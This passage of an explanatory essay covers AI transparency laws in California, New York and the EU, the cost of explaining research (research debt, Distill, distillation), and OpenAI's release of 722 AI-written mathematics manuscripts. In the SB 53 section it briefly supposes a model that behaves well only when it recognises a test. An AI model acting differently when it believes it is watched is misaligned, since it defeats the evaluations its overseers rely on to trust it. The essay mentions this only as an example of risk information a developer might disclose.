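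A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system released since 2022, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. xAI sued the state over that law in December 2025, arguing that it forced the company to give up trade secrets.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. So the law mostly separates safety information from design details, but a company can still remove safety information that is also a trade secret. If a developer found that its model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and fixed this with a new training technique, it would have to summarise the relevant risk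 assessment and its result. It could probably withhold the technique, even though other developers may have the same problem. Loosemore described a more serious form of this difficulty with his own design.

Some reports go only to officials. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). These reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers. This confidentiality should make companies more candid, but the summary won't tell customers whose model failed.

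New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and to keep an unredacted copy for as long as they offered the model, plus five years. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

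The final act allows redactions on much the same grounds. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. They must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The act also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. California has a similar rule. This ban may do more for trust than the required documents. Outsiders still can't check most of what a company claims about an unpublished system, but the company now risks a penalty if it lies.

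### The European Union's separate audiences

The EU AI Act requires companies to document design details, but most of them don't have to be made public. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and main design choices, as well as the data, computing power and energy used. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

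| | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each model, summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Design and training details on request, and incident reports and risk assessments for the most powerful models |

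The public summary of training data is the main exception to this confidentiality. In the official template, larger companies list the top 10 percent of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content. The summary is meant to help authors and publishers enforce their rights, and it gives them some of the kind of information that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Safety researchers can also use the list, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular test was in the training data.

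The European law also treats DeepSeek differently from Google. A developer that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture, doesn't have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But even an open developer has to summarise its training data, which DeepSeek has kept back.

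The American laws may not have applied to R1. Based on the size and training data DeepSeek reported, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York now covers the same models as California. A company that learns to build capable models with less computation can therefore stay outside both states' rules, even if its models are as dangerous as those of a company that uses more.

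### Enforcement and criticism

These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. New York can't penalise anyone before 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 but does not appear to have done so yet. California does not appear to have announced a penalty either. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The European maximum is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

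In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the complaint only because the framework was public, and they didn't need design details to do so.

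Some critics think states should not regulate frontier AI at all. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in December 2025, aimed at limiting state AI laws. Companies have long complained that they would have to follow different rules in each state. This worry is reasonable in general, but New York reduced it by copying so much from California. A single published model card can satisfy both states' reporting rules if it includes the required items.

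Others think the laws require too little. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to say whether they used outside evaluators. A company can also write its own framework, and because the state can penalise it for breaking that framework, the safest course for its lawyers is to promise less or to be vague. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one ambiguous condition, and OpenAI could avoid another like it by clarifying the condition or removing it.

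## What writing up research costs

The disclosure laws require a few large companies to write certain reports. Other developers can decide that writing isn't worth the time. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave this reason for most of MIRI's unpublished research. It may sometimes be an excuse, but writing does take time, and several groups have tried to make it faster or find someone else to do it.

### Research debt

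Programmers call the future trouble caused by writing code in a hurry "technical debt". *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) applied the idea to research. An author who explains a result badly saves a few hours, but every reader then spends extra hours working out what it means. The total time spent is roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the author's time, *b* is the time each reader needs, and *N* is the number of readers.

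Suppose an author could spend 20 more hours on a paper and cut each reader's time from ten hours to six. The extra work would save as much time as it took if the paper had five readers, and a net 180 hours if it had fifty. Chris Olah, who wrote most of the essay, averaged more than 100,000 readers per blog post, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours in total.

A researcher who expects only five people to read about a design has little reason to polish the explanation, though a bad explanation may be the reason so few people read it.

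Olah and Carter thought that explaining an idea well often changes the idea, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. If they were right, hiring a science writer, as some of MIRI's readers suggested in 2013, could not have solved MIRI's problem.

Olah and Carter also considered why so few researchers do this work. Some want their results to look difficult, and some don't want competitors to catch up. In their experience, most good researchers weren't like that, but had more to gain from new results because their colleagues didn't count an explanation as a real contribution. This was a fair impression of machine learning in 2017, when the big laboratories published freely, but competition probably matters more now.

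### Distill

Olah and several colleagues started Distill, an online machine learning journal, so that researchers could get academic credit for explaining things. Its articles had interactive diagrams, and some let readers run experiments in a browser. Few researchers had the design skills for this, so volunteer editors helped them improve their diagrams and writing.

In a review of its first year or so as a journal, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers for only 12 papers. Editors spent as much as 20 to 80 hours on an article, but the benefit to readers could easily justify that. If the readers had divided evenly among the papers, each paper would have had about 83,000, and saving each reader a little over two seconds would have made up for 50 hours of editing.

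However, the volunteers did this work for readers on top of their normal jobs. By 2018 the editors had far more to do than they could manage, and some authors were getting slow, indecisive reviews. The editors also worried that their high standards encouraged people to hold back early results.

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that it might extend indefinitely. Editors had often spent 50 hours or more on an early submission, about as much work as writing a short article of their own, and several volunteers had burned out. Some of the strain came from having to decide whether to reject an article after coaching its author for weeks.

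Distill's editors no longer believed in their original plan. They found that some institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, while others were unimpressed even by one in a journal. Authors mostly lacked time and an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. Distill had moved some of the work of explaining research to a few unpaid editors without reducing it much. A funder could have paid the editors, but they would still have had to judge the people they coached.

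Ordinary journals need less work from their editors but are slow. In 2013 Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found that the average article took about nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. A developer who wants criticism before building the next part of a system can't wait that long.

### Cheaper ways to explain research

One solution is to hire researchers who write easily, because they don't have to explain their work to a writer first. In a public Q&A (MIRI 2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, said it was giving priority to recruits "who can write well and quickly". But few people are good at both research and writing.

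In the same session, a reader asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year. Soares answered that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought the logical induction paper was important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and done it faster. Another possible answer, he said, was that he had overestimated how many concepts they shared when he explained MIRI's reasoning to Open Philanthropy, which wasted a lot of time.

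In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to make explanation a separate job. His "Call For Distillers" asked for people to explain other researchers' technical work, independently or as the regular partner of one researcher or team. He said one of his own posts came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, because it was so hard to explain. Around the same time, other people began planning a training course, which they later turned into a kind of study circle and advertised in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*.

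*How to get people to produce more great exposition*, a LessWrong post, argued that hardly anyone knows how to produce good explanations reliably, so encouraging and paying more people to try would yield a lot of mediocre ones. Wentworth broadly agreed and admitted that his call for more explanations had not addressed the main obstacle. He still thought money could help, because funders should find it unusually easy to spot the few people who explain things well. The main danger is that a smooth explanation can make readers overestimate how well they understand something. He suggested that readers test themselves by using what they have learned.

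One researcher replied that most of the distillations he had seen, including many of his own, were useful exercises for the writer but helped almost no one else. The practice is a good reason for a student to write one, but his experience also suggests that a developer can't count on volunteers to turn rough work into something an expert can check.

Interpretability teams have found a form of publication that takes less work. Olah went on to lead this research at Anthropic, where since 2023 his team has posted short, informal updates as well as long papers. The team asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts similar notes. In March 2025 it used one to report that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful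 requests. Researchers can easily leave a disappointing result like that unpublished if the only alternative is a full paper, though sharing it can save other teams months of work.

These notes take little work to write because their readers are specialists who already know the background. Voss or Loosemore could have posted rough notes too, but nobody else was working on the same design, so readers would have needed much more explanation.

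### A break-even example

In a hypothetical example, a developer needs 300 hours to write up a design, which is six to seven and a half weeks at the 40 to 50 hours a week that MIRI's staff typically worked in 2016. The design has a 50 percent chance of containing a flaw that would waste 4,000 hours of work, so the expected loss is 2,000 hours. The expected saving from the write-up is those 2,000 hours multiplied by the chance that a reader finds the flaw in time.

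| Chance that a reader finds an existing flaw | Expected saving | Net result after 300 hours of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 hours | Loses 100 hours |
| 15% | 300 hours | Breaks even |
| 20% | 400 hours | Gains 100 hours |

The result depends on whether competent readers exist. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, the developer needs nine of them for the chance that at least one finds it to exceed 15 percent. Readers who can't follow the design don't raise that chance, and OpenCog had trouble finding even a few who could.

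A write-up takes readers' time as well as the developer's. If nine people spend 40 hours each on it, that is 360 hours, more than the developer spent writing. The readers may learn enough to justify that time, but if they don't, the write-up is worthwhile only for the developer.

Developers can also find flaws themselves while explaining a design, as Tymes did with his plasma calculator. Distill gives the similar example of Gabriel Goh, who discovered gaps in his own understanding by building an interactive diagram for his article on momentum, a method for speeding up neural network training. If writing gives the developer a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw and readers have a separate 10 percent chance, the combined chance is 19 percent. The expected saving is then 380 hours, so writing is worth the time even though neither chance would be enough alone.

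Rough notes are worth writing for far fewer readers. If they take 30 hours to write, they break even when the chance of finding the flaw is only 1.5 percent. A developer could start with notes and write the full account only if somebody competent takes an interest.

A developer who publishes may also lose a lead over rivals. Suppose a rival would learn enough from the design that the developer would give up 500 hours of work to prevent it. That brings the total to 800 hours, and readers would need a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw to justify publishing. However, this loss comes from publishing the account, not from writing it. The developer could show it to a few experts in confidence and keep most of the lead.

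The only harm in the example is wasted work. If the flaw could make a powerful AI dangerous, everyone would be at risk, and a developer who considered only his own hours would write too little.

### When machines do the writing

Language models can now produce research papers much faster than people can check them. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People helped prepare and formalise these results, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

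The 722 manuscripts followed on 6 October. They cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. All 372 took the equivalent of roughly 1,100 hours.

Some of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported such proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34 percent. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share at 42 percent. The figure may have risen because OpenAI had promised to add more proofs, or the two counts may have used different rules. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos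 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42 percent in late November.

Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone stated this in Lean with a definition that accidentally counted every odd number as prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is much less work than checking a hundred-page proof, but it still needs an expert.

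OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them, and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one withdrawn manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, so the withdrawals aren't clear evidence that outside readers caught what OpenAI had missed. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

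Outside readers made slower progress. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once had he been refereeing it for a journal.

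This is research debt on a large scale. OpenAI spent very little on each explanation and left the rest of the work to mathematicians. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript (another illustrative figure), one person would need more than 14 years to check the whole collection.

A reader with the right background can still get a lot from some of these papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reported that solutions to two very different problems used a trick from his own work, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". He could recognise the trick quickly because he had spent years using it. Only a few people will have that kind of background for most of the 372 results.

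Machines may also take over some of the checking. In early September 2026 Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had expected to take years. But AI cannot yet reliably judge informal proofs. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about one of the headline results, the model called it a serious hallucination. The model may have been right, or it may have dismissed a correct proof because the claim was so surprising, and Lee would have needed an expert to tell her which.

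Even if checking results becomes easy, people will still have to understand them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas once they understood them. An independent group of mathematicians recommended in September that funders pay for the work of understanding results, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences, so it is offering to pay part of the cost it created, whereas Distill's readers never offered its editors any such funding.

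Other fields have had similar trouble with less impressive material. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, because language models had made them quick to write and volunteer moderators could not keep up. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because they were getting too many worthless ones, often written by AI.

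An AGI design would be harder to check than a mathematical proof. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what it has to establish, but nobody can yet state formally what it means for a design to produce general intelligence or be safe. A developer in 2026 can give a language model his notes and have a readable draft the same day, so lack of time is a weaker reason not to publish than it was in 2013. But he still has to make sure the draft describes his actual system, and the few experts who could judge it now have much more to read.
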